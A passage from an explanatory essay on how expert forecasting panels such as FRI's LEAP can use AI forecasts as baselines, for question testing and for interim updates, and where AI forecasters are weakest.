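Whenever a new model enters the top four, FRI could run the old and new groups together for a few weeks and publish both medians, so that readers don't mistake a change of models for a change in risk.

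AIRO also produces conditional forecasts. Each model forecasts the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index in six months, then forecasts the risks assuming faster or slower progress. When each model assumed a score at its own 75th percentile, the forecast for an AI-caused catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42, from 0.47% to about 0.67%. The condition is a good choice because it will resolve within months, although the catastrophe forecast can't be checked until 2030.

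### Experts, a crowd and three AI systems

In July 2026, Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists that monitors American democracy, compared forecasts of six events from its experts, the Metaculus community and three AI companies: Mantic, Preseen and FutureSearch. Readers can also see each AI system's reasoning.

Mantic's system made its forecasts on June 16, the expert survey closed on July 27, and the Metaculus figures are from August 11. The Metaculus crowd therefore had eight more weeks of news than Mantic's system. An organizer who wants to know who forecasts better should collect everyone's answers within a few days of each other, or at least record the dates, as Bright Line Watch does.

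Six events are also far too few to rank the forecasters. The comparison is more useful for showing why they disagree, since a reader can look for a fact that one system found and another missed. Bright Line Watch keeps questions on the page after they resolve or Metaculus cancels them, so nobody can drop the ones that went badly.

### What a panel can use AI forecasts for

A panel could post an AI forecast and a simple trend forecast as baselines for every question. At a few dollars each, AI forecasts for a six-question wave might cost $20 or $30, while LEAP's second wave cost about $46,000 in experts' fees. Astral Codex Ten's *Suggest Questions For The 2027 ACX/Metaculus Prediction Contest* announces that Metaculus will post its own AI forecasts on every question in that contest.

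The organizer should collect the AI forecasts while the wave is open and hide them until panelists have answered. If she waits until the outcomes are known, a newer model may already have learned them, and telling it to ignore them doesn't work well. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites a study that found a 52% gap in Brier scores when researchers asked models to pretend not to know the outcomes. She should also save the model version, the prompt and the sources. Even then, the AI forecasts are less useful as a baseline if many panelists have consulted AI themselves.

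When the panel and the AI system disagree widely, the organizer has a reason to read the rationales before publishing. The panelists may know something that isn't online, or one side may have misread the question.

Combining AI and panel forecasts may also improve accuracy. In Metaculus's spring contest, the professionals scored better on 64% of the questions, but the bots won many of theirs by larger margins, so the overall scores were nearly equal. The two groups evidently did well on different questions. An organizer can test a combined forecast on the panel's resolved questions before relying on it.

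**Updates between waves.** FRI plans to repeat a LEAP question about once a year, but it can run AI models every week. A sudden change in the AI forecast could be a reason to ask the panel a question again early. The organizer would first need to measure how much the forecast varies when nothing has happened, by running the same model several times on the same day.

She shouldn't adjust the experts' old forecast to match changes in the AI forecast. Suppose the experts gave 2% in June and the AI forecast has since risen from 6% to 9%. Raising the experts' figure by half, to 3%, would give the public an opinion that no expert has expressed.

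**Testing draft questions.** Before any expert sees a draft question, the organizer can have several AI systems answer it and explain how they interpreted it. If one takes the classroom question to cover all students and another only those who use a tutor, she has found the ambiguity for a few dollars. If they all agree, she still needs to try the draft on people, because similar models may make the same assumption.

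### Where AI forecasts are weakest

AI forecasters have the least evidence behind them on the long-range questions that make LEAP most useful. Comparisons with people mostly cover the next few months, and competent AI forecasters haven't existed long enough to build a long-range record. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at Mantic, told the Hindustan Times that he thinks human judgment still has an edge when forecasting years ahead.

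Conditional forecasts are another weakness. FRI researchers told Astral Codex Ten in November 2026 that they thought AI systems were still worse than top superforecasters at conditional forecasts, but expected the systems to improve gradually. AI may eventually help with causal questions as well. An AI system can work through all 1,024 combinations of ten yes-or-no conditions, which is too many for a person, so it could change one condition while holding the other nine fixed. FRI is testing causal forecasts with Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what happens. Researchers can't rerun real events this way, though a game is much simpler than an economy.

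AI forecasters, like human ones, have also underestimated AI progress. Astral Codex Ten reports that in summer 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year. According to the FRI researchers, asking an AI system to adopt the views of people who expect very fast progress doesn't fix this, because the system raises its forecasts on every AI question without working out what fast progress would imply for each one.

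Running more models helps less than it seems to, because they are trained on much of the same text and use many of the same articles. AIRO's four models at launch came from only two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic. If the models' errors had a correlation of 0.8, the four together would be about as informative as 1.2 independent forecasters. Some bot makers include a model because its errors differ from the others', and FRI could do something similar by allowing only one model per company.

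Replacing panelists with AI would save the most money, but the organizer would no longer measure what experts believe. LEAP's median economist forecast 3% yearly growth to 2030 under rapid AI progress, while its median computer scientist forecast 5%. An AI forecast of 4% might prove more accurate than either, but it wouldn't show that the two professions disagree. The organizer could ask an AI system to predict each profession's answer, but she would have to survey economists and computer scientists to check its predictions.
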